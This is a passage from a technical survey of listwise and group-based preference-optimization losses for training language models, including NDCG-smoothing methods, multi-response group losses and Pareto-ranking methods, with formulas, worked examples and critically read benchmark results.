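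| Loss | Gemma 2, 2B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise DPO | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| Best response against several others | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| DPO on all pairs ("LambdaRank") | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| ListMLE | 49.8% | 38.0% |

With Gemma, ListMLE beat all-pairs DPO by 6 points, whereas in LiPO it had never done clearly better. With Mistral, ListMLE trailed by 2.3 points. These results support using more than one pair per prompt, but they don't identify the best loss or provide evidence about lambda weights.

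The choice of reward model could also change which loss performed best. Jin and colleagues trained another 7B Mistral model with labels from LLM-Blender, a relatively weak reward model. DPO on all pairs won 34.9 percent of comparisons, and the loss that contrasts the best response with several others won 31.6 percent. With a stronger reward model, DPO on all pairs won 35.8 percent and the other loss won 41.5 percent.

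## Losses that optimize a ranking metric, from late 2024

LiPO-λ uses a ranking metric only to weight each pair. Two methods published in October 2024 make the metric itself the training objective by maximizing a smooth approximation of NDCG. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) introduced OPO, and *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduced direct ranking preference optimization (DRPO).

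### Why NDCG has no useful gradient

As Burges and colleagues pointed out for web search, a ranking metric changes only when items swap places. In the four-response example, the current order B, C, A, D has an NDCG of 0.875. Suppose training gradually raises A's implicit reward from 0.5. NDCG stays at 0.875 until A passes C at 0.8, then jumps to 0.911, and jumps again to 1 when A passes B at 1.0. Between the jumps, the gradient of NDCG is zero, so gradient descent on NDCG would not raise A's reward.

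### A relaxed permutation matrix

A permutation matrix describes a sort. It has a row for each position and a column for each response, with a 1 where the response holds that position and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the vector of the responses' gains puts the gains in the order of the sorted responses, so the position discounts can be applied.

OPO replaces the ones and zeros with fractions, using a 2019 method called NeuralSort. For K responses with implicit rewards s, the entry for position i and response j is

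$$\hat P_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j - \sum_l |s_j - s_l|}{\tau}\right)$$

In the first row, the factor K + 1 − 2i is positive and favors high scores. In the last row it is negative and favors low ones. The sum of distances is smallest for scores in the middle of the list, which helps the middle rows pick out the right responses. The temperature τ controls how closely the result resembles a true sort. These are the first-place shares in the example:

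| τ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact sort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Each row adds up to one, but the columns may not. With τ = 1, C holds 1.15 places in total and D only 0.80, so C's gain counts too much. OPO corrects this with Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales columns and rows in turn until both add up to one. With P̃ for the scaled matrix and G for the gains, the loss is

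$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPO}} = -\frac{1}{\mathrm{maxDCG}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(\tilde P\, G)_i}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

With τ = 1, the smoothed NDCG in the example is 0.89, close to the true value, so the loss is −0.89. Scaling all the scores has the same effect as scaling 1/τ, so only the ratio of β to τ matters, and changing β at a fixed τ changes the smoothing.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ApproxNDCG, an older loss that smooths the positions instead of the matrix:

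$$\hat\tau_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma\big(\alpha(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

The estimated position of each response is one plus the approximate number of responses that outscore it. A higher α makes the approximation more exact but can make the gradient worse. With α = 25, the value in the paper's main experiments, the estimated positions of B, C, A and D are 1.01, 1.99, 3.00 and 4.00. The gradient is tiny, and it slightly lowers the score of A, the best response. Raising A's score would push C down from second place, where the discount is steeper, and at first the metric would lose more from C's fall than it would gain from A's rise. With α = 1, the approximation is smooth enough that the gradient raises A's score.

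OPO's experiments fit this pattern, since performance tended to fall as the approximation came closer to true NDCG. The best results came from a loose approximation, which weakens the argument that the method works because it optimizes NDCG directly.

### A differentiable sorting network

DRPO sorts by comparing neighbors. An odd-even sorting network first compares positions 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, then positions 2 and 3, and repeats this for K layers. An ordinary network swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. DRPO swaps them partially, by a fraction h that depends on x, the second score minus the first:

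$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -1/(16\alpha x) & \alpha x < -0.25 \\ \alpha x + 0.5 & -0.25 \le \alpha x \le 0.25 \\ 1 - 1/(16\alpha x) & \alpha x > 0.25 \end{cases}$$

Here α is the steepness. If the responses start in the order A, B, C, D and α = 1, the first comparison has x = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and h = 0.875. The first position then holds 87.5 percent of B and 12.5 percent of A. After all four layers, it holds 67 percent of B, 16 percent each of A and C, and 1 percent of D. Every partial swap preserves the row and column sums, so the network needs no Sinkhorn scaling. The fraction h approaches 0 and 1 slowly, which leaves some gradient for badly misplaced responses.

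DRPO then averages the labels ψ at each position d with these shares and computes NDCG from the averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diffNDCG}} = -\frac{1}{\mathrm{maxDCG}} \sum_{d=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi'_d} - 1}{\log_2(1+d)}, \qquad \psi' = P_{\mathrm{soft}}^{\top}\,\psi$$

With the implicit rewards as scores, the smoothed NDCG in the example is 0.88. DRPO normally uses a different score, however:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|} + \tau\, q(y) - \beta\, V_{q(y)}$$

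The first term is the length-normalized score. In the second, q is the response's rank, starting at 0 for the best, and τ is now a margin. Worse responses get a larger bonus, so a better response must lead a worse one by τ times the difference in their ranks, much as in BRIO. V is a running average of past scores at the same rank, and subtracting it adjusts the margins during training.

Zhou and colleagues say this score maximizes the absolute likelihood of preferred responses. But the loss, like DPO's, depends only on score differences, so it doesn't enforce that.

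### Results for DRPO

The main test used Anthropic's HH data and lists of eight responses, six from a fine-tuned Qwen1.5 model with 4 billion parameters and two from the dataset. A public reward model supplied the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's response over the dataset's preferred one, with the uncertainties Zhou and colleagues report.

| Training | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Qwen1.5, 1.8B |
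|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 20.3 ± 5.7% | 37.4 ± 4.5% |
| DPO, one pair | 28.3 ± 3.4% | 47.6 ± 3.3% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9 ± 1.0% | 56.2 ± 1.6% |
| Listwise DPO (ListMLE) | 35.7 ± 6.6% | 55.1 ± 4.7% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6 ± 4.3% | 63.0 ± 2.6% |
| PiRank | 26.1 ± 2.6% | 50.7 ± 2.4% |
| DRPO | 42.8 ± 5.0% | 69.1 ± 3.3% |

DRPO led LiPO-λ by 6 to 7 points, though the ranges overlap for the smaller model and barely avoid overlapping for the larger. Much of the lead seems to come from the new score. When implicit rewards replaced that score, DRPO's win rate on the 0.5B model was 38.3 ± 3.4 percent, too close to LiPO-λ's to establish a difference.

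PiRank, a 2021 search-ranking loss that also smooths NDCG, through NeuralSort, did worse than all-pairs DPO. With DRPO's score, it rose to 42.4 percent on the smaller model and 66.6 percent on the larger, nearly matching DRPO. Adding that score to one-pair DPO improved it by only 1 to 3 points, so the score seems to work best with a listwise loss.

Zhou and colleagues also used DRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for LiPO-λ and 15.1 percent for DPO. On MT-Bench, DRPO and DPO both scored 7.3, and LiPO-λ scored 7.4.

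### Results for OPO

Zhao and colleagues built lists of eight responses from UltraFeedback's responses and new ones from a Llama 3 model, labeled by the reward model ArmoRM. Each list contains the two best and two worst responses to a prompt, plus four others drawn at random. In 2025 they renamed the method permutative preference alignment and added a Llama 3.1 model in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*. The table gives win rates against each starting model, first those judged by a separate preference model, then those judged by GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

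| Loss | Qwen2, 0.5B | Mistral, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst response | 60.8%, 58.0% | 71.9%, 74.8% | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8%, 57.2% | 85.3%, 82.8% | 73.0%, 59.6% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 63.3%, 61.0% | 84.1%, 83.3% | 72.8%, 60.2% |
| ListMLE | 63.0%, 57.1% | 83.8%, 83.5% | 72.5%, 59.8% |
| LiPO-λ | 62.3%, 58.7% | 85.1%, 86.1% | 71.8%, 60.4% |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5%, 58.2% | 82.0%, 85.8% | – |
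| OPO | 64.3%, 61.6% | 85.0%, 87.5% | 74.3%, 61.3% |

OPO scores highest in five of the six comparisons, but it leads the next-best loss by at most 1.4 points. The results have no error ranges. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 60 percent has a sampling error of more than 3 points in either direction.

On AlpacaEval, the Mistral models trained with OPO, LiPO-λ and ApproxNDCG wrote longer answers than those trained with all-pairs DPO, the hinge loss or ListMLE. The first three each won at least 85.8 percent of comparisons, and the other three won at most 83.5 percent. GPT-4's bias toward long answers could also explain part of this gap.

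Twenty raters compared OPO's answers with those of three other models, on 300 pairs in total. OPO won 68 percent of the time against the starting model, but only 55 percent against DPO and 54 percent against LiPO-λ. With about 100 pairs per model, the last two results could be due to chance.

OPO's advantage also depended on long lists. With the Qwen2 model and lists of four, OPO scored 62.9 percent under the preference model, below all-pairs DPO, the hinge loss and ListMLE. It moved ahead only with lists of six or more responses. Longer lists increase training time, but the choice of loss hardly affects it. Training the Mistral model took about three and a half hours on single pairs and 12 to 13 hours on lists of eight with almost any loss.

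### Losses for the top of the list

A loss can also ignore the order of the weaker responses. In the Plackett–Luce model, this means stopping after the first k choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{m=1}^{k} \log \frac{\exp(s_m)}{\sum_{j=m}^{K} \exp(s_j)}$$

In the four-response example, the loss is 1.47 for k = 1 and 2.19 for k = 2, compared with 2.43 for the full ranking. With k = 2, the loss still favors scoring A and B above C and D, but the order of C and D has no effect. The top-k loss suits data where people name their favorites and leave the rest unordered. K-order ranking preference optimization (2025) also focuses on the top of the ranking. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) treats pairwise, single-best and top-k feedback as different observations of the same choices, fits them all by maximum likelihood, and reports better alignment than with pairs alone.

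Discarding the lower positions can hurt performance. When Zhao and colleagues computed NDCG from only the top four positions of their eight-response lists, the Qwen2 model's win rate fell from 64.3 to 61.9 percent. Even if developers care only about the best answer, comparisons among the others may help the policy learn what makes an answer good.

Some later pairwise losses also change which pairs receive the most weight. FocalPO (2025), which Zhao and colleagues liken to NDCG, emphasizes pairs that the model already ranks correctly, whereas DPO gives its largest updates to badly misordered pairs. Smoothed NDCG can resemble FocalPO because a response far below its proper place has almost no gradient when the approximation is sharp.

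### Does a ranking metric fit a single answer?

NDCG's position discounts were designed for people who read down a page of search results. A chatbot user normally sees one sampled answer, so the second-ranked answer has no value to that user, though it still counts toward NDCG. When the user sees only one answer, the natural target is its expected quality. LIRE, a 2024 method that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* groups with LiPO, comes close to this target by turning the candidates' scores into probabilities and using rewards to guide them. A smoothed NDCG restricted to first place has nearly the same form, and both resemble minimum risk training.

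NDCG can be defended as a good training signal even if no user reads down the list. It uses graded labels and penalizes errors at the top more than errors lower down. The discounts work as adjustable weights, and their exact form seems unimportant, since both teams replaced the logarithm with other decreasing functions and found only small differences. With DRPO on the 0.5B model, win rates ranged from 40.4 to 43.4 percent, with uncertainties of 4 to 5 percentage points.

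Zhao and colleagues add that a low DPO loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. In the four-response example, the average loss over all pairs is 0.53, lower than the 0.693 of a tied pair, even though A is in third place. The DPO loss can also guarantee the correct order, but only by a stricter test. If the sum over all pairs is below 0.693, every pair must be correct.

Normalization partly defeats the purpose of graded labels, because NDCG divides by the best DCG available in each list. If a list has two responses, labeled 0.90 and 0.85, putting them in the wrong order lowers NDCG by 0.02. If the labels are 0.10 and 0.05, the same mistake lowers it by 0.14. A small and possibly meaningless difference between two bad answers has about eight times the effect of an equal difference between two good ones.

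It is also uncertain how well a model's ability to rank responses predicts the quality of those it writes. Zhou and colleagues found that NDCG and win rate rose together across training checkpoints, but their win rate came from a reward model, and both measures would rise during any successful training run. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tested ranking losses on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All the losses improved the rank correlation with the target order. The paper's own method, f-RPO, also had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval, but these varied widely, with its total-variation version winning 94.8 percent of comparisons against the untrained 3B Llama model and only 55.3 percent against the 8B one.

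The earlier results for DPO on summaries and RRHF on mathematics are also reasons for caution, because in both cases a model could rank responses more accurately without writing better ones.

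## Large groups of responses and training on the model's own samples, 2024 to 2026

LiPO-λ and the NDCG losses need a score or a rank for every response. Much of the data developers now collect has more responses per prompt but less detailed labels. Methods such as GRPO made it routine to sample eight or more responses to each prompt, and in mathematics and coding a program often labels them only as right or wrong. Such a group has no ranking among the right answers or among the wrong ones. Standard DPO uses one response from each side and discards the rest, which Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) criticize in *Multi-Preference Optimization*. RSO also sampled many responses, but only once, before training, and then formed pairs, whereas the newer losses use the whole group together.

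### One winner and many negatives

The simplest group has one good response and several bad ones. Recommendation data naturally takes this form, because it records what a user chose but does not rank the items the user did not choose. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained language models to predict a user's next choice. The prompt describes the user's past choices, the good response is the title of the item the user chose next, and the bad responses are randomly sampled titles.

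To derive a loss, they add up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all rankings that put the winner first. The order of the losers drops out, leaving only the first factor of the formula. With s for the implicit rewards, y_w for the winner and N for the set of negatives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\exp(s_w) + \sum_{j \in N} \exp(s_j)}$$

With one negative, this equals the DPO loss. It also equals InfoNCA when the soft labels give all their weight to one response.

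The gradient raises the winner and pushes the negatives down by the same total amount, divided in proportion to exp(s), so the negatives with the highest scores fall the most. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because it concentrates training on "hard" negatives, the ones the model is most likely to confuse with the winner. In the four-response example, the gradient raises the winner, A, with a weight of 0.77 and lowers B, C and D with weights of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.08. B, the second-best response, receives about half of the downward push. Random items from a catalog rarely include a near-winner, but samples from a good language model often do, so a hard negative among them may be another good answer.

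*STAIF* avoids this problem by constructing clearly worse negatives. It generates three, from versions of the instruction that remove half of the subjective requirements, remove all of them, or reverse their meaning. Training Qwen2.5-7B with all three negatives instead of one raised strict accuracy from 76.3 to 79.4 percent on IFEval and from 34.0 to 38.4 percent on IFBench, two tests of instruction following. The gains for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model were similar. After a second training stage with GRPO, the advantage of multiple negatives shrank to between 2 and 3 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the three negatives differ in kind, so variety may have mattered as much as number.

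### Several positives against several negatives

With more than one good response, a developer has to decide what it means for one set to beat another. Gupta and colleagues imagine drawing a single response from the group, with each response's chance proportional to exp(s), and maximize the probability that it comes from the positive set P:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in P} \exp(s_i)}{\sum_{i \in P} \exp(s_i) + \sum_{j \in N} \exp(s_j)}$$

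They call the method multi-preference optimization (MPO). *CARMO* (2024) describes it under its earlier name, simultaneous weighted preference optimization (SWEPO).

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares MPO with three other losses for the same kind of data. One averages the DPO loss over every positive-negative pair, another applies the Softmax-DPO loss to each positive in turn, and the third compares only the average scores of the two sets. In the table, A and B from the four-response example are the positives, and C and D are the negatives. The index i runs over the p positives and j over the n negatives. The last four columns show how strongly each loss raises or lowers each score.

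| Loss | Formula | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | $\frac{1}{pn}\sum_{i,j} \log(1+e^{s_j-s_i})$ | 0.49 | +0.21 | +0.16 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Softmax | $\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i} \log(1+\sum_j e^{s_j-s_i})$ | 0.86 | +0.32 | +0.26 | −0.45 | −0.12 |
| MPO | $-\log \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.24 | −0.31 | −0.08 |
| Margin | $\log(1+e^{\bar s_N-\bar s_P})$ | 0.44 | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

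The all-pairs loss weights each response by how poorly its score is separated from the scores on the other side, so A gets more weight than B, and C more than D. The softmax loss does the same but puts even more weight on C, the high-scoring negative. The margin loss gives all responses on the same side equal weight.

MPO is the only one of the four that raises B more than A, although A's score is lower. Its numerator is a sum, so the positive with the highest score contributes the most to it and is raised the most. If B's score became high enough, the loss would approach zero even with A below both negatives. That is acceptable when one good answer is enough, but it could make the policy's answers less varied.

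When numerical rewards are available, Gupta and colleagues split the group at its average reward. The average label in the example is 0.54, so C, with a label of 0.55, joins A and B on the positive side. The loss then falls to 0.09 and no longer corrects the policy's main mistake, ranking A below B and C. A weighted version of MPO adds to each score inside the loss a bonus proportional to the distance between the response's reward and the average. With a factor of 1, A's share of the upward push rises from 25 to 32 percent, but B still receives the most.

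A theoretical argument also supports using sets. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on alignment bias that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses per prompt, so halving the bound takes four times as many responses. Two responses may happen to differ in length or tone as well as quality, and these incidental differences tend to average out in a larger group. Gupta and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 up to about 17.5 percent higher than that of the strongest baseline.

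A successor, *AMPO* (2025), avoids the computation of training on every sample by keeping only a small subset of the many responses the current policy generates. It selects this subset for extreme rewards, diversity or similar criteria, splits it into positives and negatives, and trains with a loss that compares the two sets and needs no reference model.

*DGPO* (2026) uses grouped responses to teach a model which question a solution answers. A stronger model writes a reversed version of each of 817 mathematics problems, for example asking for a total when the original asked for an average. Each version gets three solutions. A question's own solutions are the positives and the solutions to its reversed counterpart are the negatives, so a negative can be correct mathematics that answers the wrong question. The loss combines the scores of the positives with a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of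 the maximum, does the same for the negatives, and applies the logistic loss to the difference. Fine-tuning on the reversed data improved average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.2 percent, and DGPO brought average gains of up to 3.6 percent.

### GroupDPO: one test for four losses

Most of these losses first appeared in separate papers with different models and data. In April 2026, Leng and colleagues tested them under the same conditions, with two kinds of training.

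In the offline setting, 16 public models wrote responses to prompts from an open preference dataset. A reward model scored the responses, and the scores were used only to pick the top of each list as positives and the bottom as negatives. The 4B Gemma 3 and 7B OLMo 3 models trained on eight positives and eight negatives per prompt, and the 32B OLMo 3.1 model trained on four of each. All three started from supervised fine-tuned checkpoints.

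In the online setting, the 4B Qwen3 base model generated eight answers to each mathematics problem during training, and a program checked them. The numbers of right and wrong answers could therefore vary by problem.

All the losses used implicit rewards divided by response length, and the main comparison added a fine-tuning term on the positive responses. The rejection fine-tuning baseline trained only on the positive responses. The offline columns below show average scores across mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks, while the online column covers only mathematics.

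| Training | Gemma 3, 4B | OLMo 3, 7B | OLMo 3.1, 32B | Qwen3, 4B, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 | – |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 | 43.1 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 | 45.7 |
| DPO, best and worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 | – |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 46.6 |
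| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 47.3 |

On the two OLMo models, every group loss beat DPO trained on a random pair, by 2.4 to 3.5 points at 7B and 1.0 to 3.1 points at 32B. The online gains were 0.9 to 1.9 points. On Gemma, no group loss had a higher average than random-pair DPO, although Leng and colleagues conclude that groups consistently outperform single pairs.

DPO on the best and worst response recovered about two thirds of the average group gain at 7B and more than nine tenths at 32B. This baseline may be slightly undertuned, because its results cover only one value of β, while the other methods were tuned over four on the smaller models. Picking the pair requires reward scores, which aren't available when responses are only labeled right or wrong.

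Most of the improvement was in mathematics. At 32B, the mathematics average was 52.8 with random-pair DPO and between 57.7 and 59.8 with the group losses. The average on all other tasks was 59.0 with random-pair DPO and between 57.3 and 59.5 with the group losses. Part of the gain may come from more training text, because the comparison holds the number of prompts constant but not the amount of text. A group of 16 contains eight times as many responses as a pair, and all offline runs on the smaller models lasted up to 1,139 steps.

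Scores for the four group losses differed by about one point on the 7B model and two on the 32B model. None was best everywhere, and the results have no error ranges. The different weightings in the four-response example therefore seem to matter little in practice. When Leng and colleagues varied the group size on the 7B model, scores generally rose from two to eight responses and then leveled off, though scores for some losses fell slightly at 16.

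The fine-tuning term had a larger effect than the choice of group loss. In online training, it raised the mathematics average by 0.7 to 3.2 points for the group losses and by 2.2 points for DPO. Without it, several runs improved at first and then collapsed. In the worst case, Gemma trained with the margin loss solved 2.8 percent of the MATH500 problems without the term and 40.4 percent with it. On the 7B model, the implicit rewards of the positive responses fell sharply under all four losses without the term, which is the same drift in absolute likelihood that DPO allows.

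### What averaging over pairs removes

Leng and colleagues explain why the all-pairs loss can benefit from a whole group of responses, even though random pairs could eventually cover the same responses. If DPO picks one positive and one negative at random from the group, its average gradient over all possible choices is exactly the all-pairs gradient. The all-pairs loss computes that average directly instead of estimating it from one pair.

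In the four-response example, with A and B as positives, there are four possible pairs. DPO raises A with a weight of 0.57 if it draws A and C, 0.27 if it draws A and D, and not at all if it draws B. The average is 0.21, the value in the all-pairs row of the earlier table. For the whole gradient, the relationship is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\mathrm{pair}} - \mu \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\mathrm{all}} - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\mathrm{pair}} - g_{\mathrm{all}} \rVert^2$$

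where μ is the average gradient over the training data. The last term is the noise from picking one pair, and it can't be negative, so all-pairs training never has more variance than random-pair training. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellization.

This argument explains only why training toward the same target would be less noisy. Variation between prompts and between sampled groups remains. The argument covers only one of the four losses, and it doesn't apply to DPO on the best and worst responses, which involves no random choice. In the experiments, all-pairs training had smaller gradients with fewer spikes than random-pair DPO. This is consistent with the argument but is not a direct measurement of the variance.

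### The memory cost of a group

A group loss is harder to fit in GPU memory than a pairwise one. To compute a gradient, training software stores the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, until the backward pass has used them. In a group loss, the weight on each response depends on the scores of the others. An ordinary implementation therefore runs the forward pass on all the responses and computes the loss before starting the backward pass, so it must store the activations of the entire group at once.

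Splitting the group into pairs saves memory but repeats computation. Eight positives and eight negatives make 64 pairs, so the model processes each response eight times.

Leng and colleagues avoid both costs by separating the weights from the gradient:

1. Run the model on every response without storing activations, and record the scores.
2. Compute from these scores how strongly the group loss would raise or lower each response.
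3. Treat these weights as fixed numbers and run the model again, forward and backward, on one response at a time.

For the all-pairs loss in the example, the last step minimizes −0.21 s_A − 0.16 s_B + 0.26 s_C + 0.11 s_D. This sum has the same gradient as the original loss at the current parameters, and the method recomputes its weights at every update. The only extra work is the additional forward pass. On a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU, memory use stayed nearly constant as groups grew, and each step took modestly longer. The ordinary implementations ran out of memory in the main experimental setting. The equivalence holds for optimizers that use only first derivatives, such as AdamW, and most language-model training uses optimizers of this kind.

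A standard implementation also wastes computation by processing the prompt again for every response. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) places the prompt once at the start of a sequence, followed by all its responses. A modified attention mask lets each response attend to the prompt but not to the other responses, and each response keeps the position numbers it would have in a separate sequence, so the results do not change.

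| Dataset | Prompt length | Longest response | Memory saved | Time saved, same batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 228 | 251 | 33% | 20% |
| Capybara | 721 | 469 | 20% | 22% |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 600 | 110 | 37% | 20% |

These measurements all use pairs. Cho also claims that training time falls by at least 37 percent, but that figure comes from multiplying the memory ratio by the time ratio, which assumes that larger batches would turn all the saved memory into speed. In the conclusion, Cho mentions memory savings of up to 80 percent, more than twice the largest saving in the paper's table. In a more direct test, using DPO to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, packing made training 1.53 times as fast, grouping sequences of similar length made it 2.62 times as fast, and doing both made it 3.22 times as fast.

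Packing should save more memory with larger groups if the responses are short. By Cho's memory formula, a 600-token prompt with eight 100-token responses would need a quarter of the usual attention memory. If each response had 5,000 tokens, as in long reasoning, the saving would shrink to 9 percent, and attention computation could grow more than sixfold because it rises with the square of the packed sequence's length. Leng's method suits long responses better because it never needs to hold two of them in memory at once.

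### How group losses relate to GRPO

GRPO's comparison within a group starts from rewards instead of a model of preferences. Each response gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

and the update raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to it. If A and B are right and C and D wrong, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The margin loss gives the same relative weights, +0.18 for each positive and −0.18 for each negative. This also holds when the numbers of right and wrong answers differ, apart from GRPO's further details such as clipping and length normalization.

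GRPO and the ranking losses differ in how the size of the update changes during training. GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, so they weight responses the same whether or not the policy already strongly favors the right answers. In the ranking losses, the weights also depend on the policy's current implicit rewards and shrink as the positives' lead over the negatives grows. If the average lead grew from 0.6 to 3, the margin loss's weights would fall from 0.18 to 0.02. Leng and colleagues did not include GRPO in their online comparison, so their results don't show which behavior is better.

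### Partial orders from several verifiers

A response may have to pass several checks, such as tests for a program or formatting requirements for an answer. GRPO needs a single reward, so developers usually reward either complete success or the share of checks passed. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) show a drawback of each in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, using three programs. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. Rewarding only complete success treats all three as equal failures. Rewarding the share of tests passed ranks the first program above the second, although the second passes a test that the first fails.

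Their method, partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), uses only comparisons that leave no such trade-off. One response ranks above another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. In the example, that puts the first program above the third and leaves the second unranked. POLPO then adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with these comparisons:

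$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{POLPO}} = -\log \sum_{\sigma \text{ consistent}} P_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

Three rankings of the programs place the first above the third. Their probabilities add up to σ(s₁ − s₃), so the loss doesn't depend on the second program and equals the DPO loss on the other two.

With a single right-or-wrong check, every right answer ranks above every wrong one. If A and B are right in the four-response example, the rankings consistent with this have a total probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.38. MPO's probability is higher, at 0.61, because MPO requires only that one draw from the group be a right answer, while POLPO requires both right answers to rank above both wrong ones. *Mult-DPO* (2026) starts from the same sum of probabilities for sets of recommended items, and Yamashita and colleagues report that it then replaces the sum with a bound that is easier to compute. POLPO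 computes the sum exactly by working through subsets of responses instead of listing every order. Eight responses have 256 subsets, and in the coding experiments the loss added less than 0.1 percent to training time.

A controlled experiment shows how training on a single reward can fail. A small policy had to fill in the branches of a FizzBuzz program, a standard beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of certain numbers with words, and each program was tested on 60 inputs. POLPO reached a 90 percent chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs for each of three versions of the task, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with a reward for complete success never reached that level within 512,000 programs. With the share of passed tests as the reward, GRPO reached it in seven of 15 runs. In the version with divisors 3 and 11, GRPO with this second reward passed 98 percent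 of tests on average at one point in training, but it had almost no chance of passing the test for 33, the input that requires both words.

The gains were smaller on language models. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a response met every requirement. MBPP and APPS are sets of programming problems, and IFM5 tests models on instructions with up to five constraints. The ± values are standard deviations over three runs, but the APPS results come from one run.

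| Training | MBPP, Qwen3 0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3 4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | IFM5, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| GRPO, complete success | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 23.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 |
| GRPO, share of checks | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 | 23.3 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
| DPO, all Pareto pairs | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 0.8 | 21.7 | 61.0 ± 0.6 |
| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 25.9 | 61.3 ± 0.2 |

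POLPO came first in every column, but the source of its advantage seems to depend on the task. On IFM5, DPO with the same Pareto comparisons did almost as well, so most of the gain over GRPO came from the comparisons or from DPO's way of using them. On the coding tasks, pairwise DPO did no better than GRPO, and only the joint likelihood of all the comparisons improved results. POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another, which can happen even when each response passes a different part of the tests.

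### Learning from winners without groups

Sampling a group requires starting the same task several times from the same state, which is easy for a mathematics problem but often impractical for an AI agent working in a live service or a security test environment. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) proposes FTW, which instead ranks past attempts at different tasks. It stores recent attempts in a buffer, repeatedly draws a few at random, and fine-tunes the policy on the best of each draw, with a KL penalty. Like RAFT, it never explicitly lowers the probability of a bad response.

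FTW doesn't train on a Plackett–Luce loss. The model appears in the theory, which derives several methods from different assumptions about how an observer picks winners from a batch. A Plackett–Luce ranking of two attempts leads to DPO. For GRPO, the observer names a single winner, with probabilities proportional to exp(G), where G is an attempt's total reward. The logarithm of that probability is

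$$G_i - \log \sum_k \exp(G_k)$$

Replacing the second term with the average reward gives GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. The result is an upper bound on the original expression, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing the bound may not maximize the expression itself. The derivation therefore shows that the two methods are related, but not that they are equivalent.

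When rewards are noisy, methods that learn only from rankings can favor a different strategy than GRPO does. Suppose one strategy always earns 0.5, while another earns 0.6 in 70 percent of attempts and nothing otherwise. A ranking method favors the second because it wins 70 percent of direct comparisons, while GRPO favors the first because its average reward is 0.5 rather than 0.42. Rankings have the advantage when a few extreme rewards would otherwise dominate the update. In a simple simulated task with such rewards, GRPO became unstable while DPO and FTW did not.

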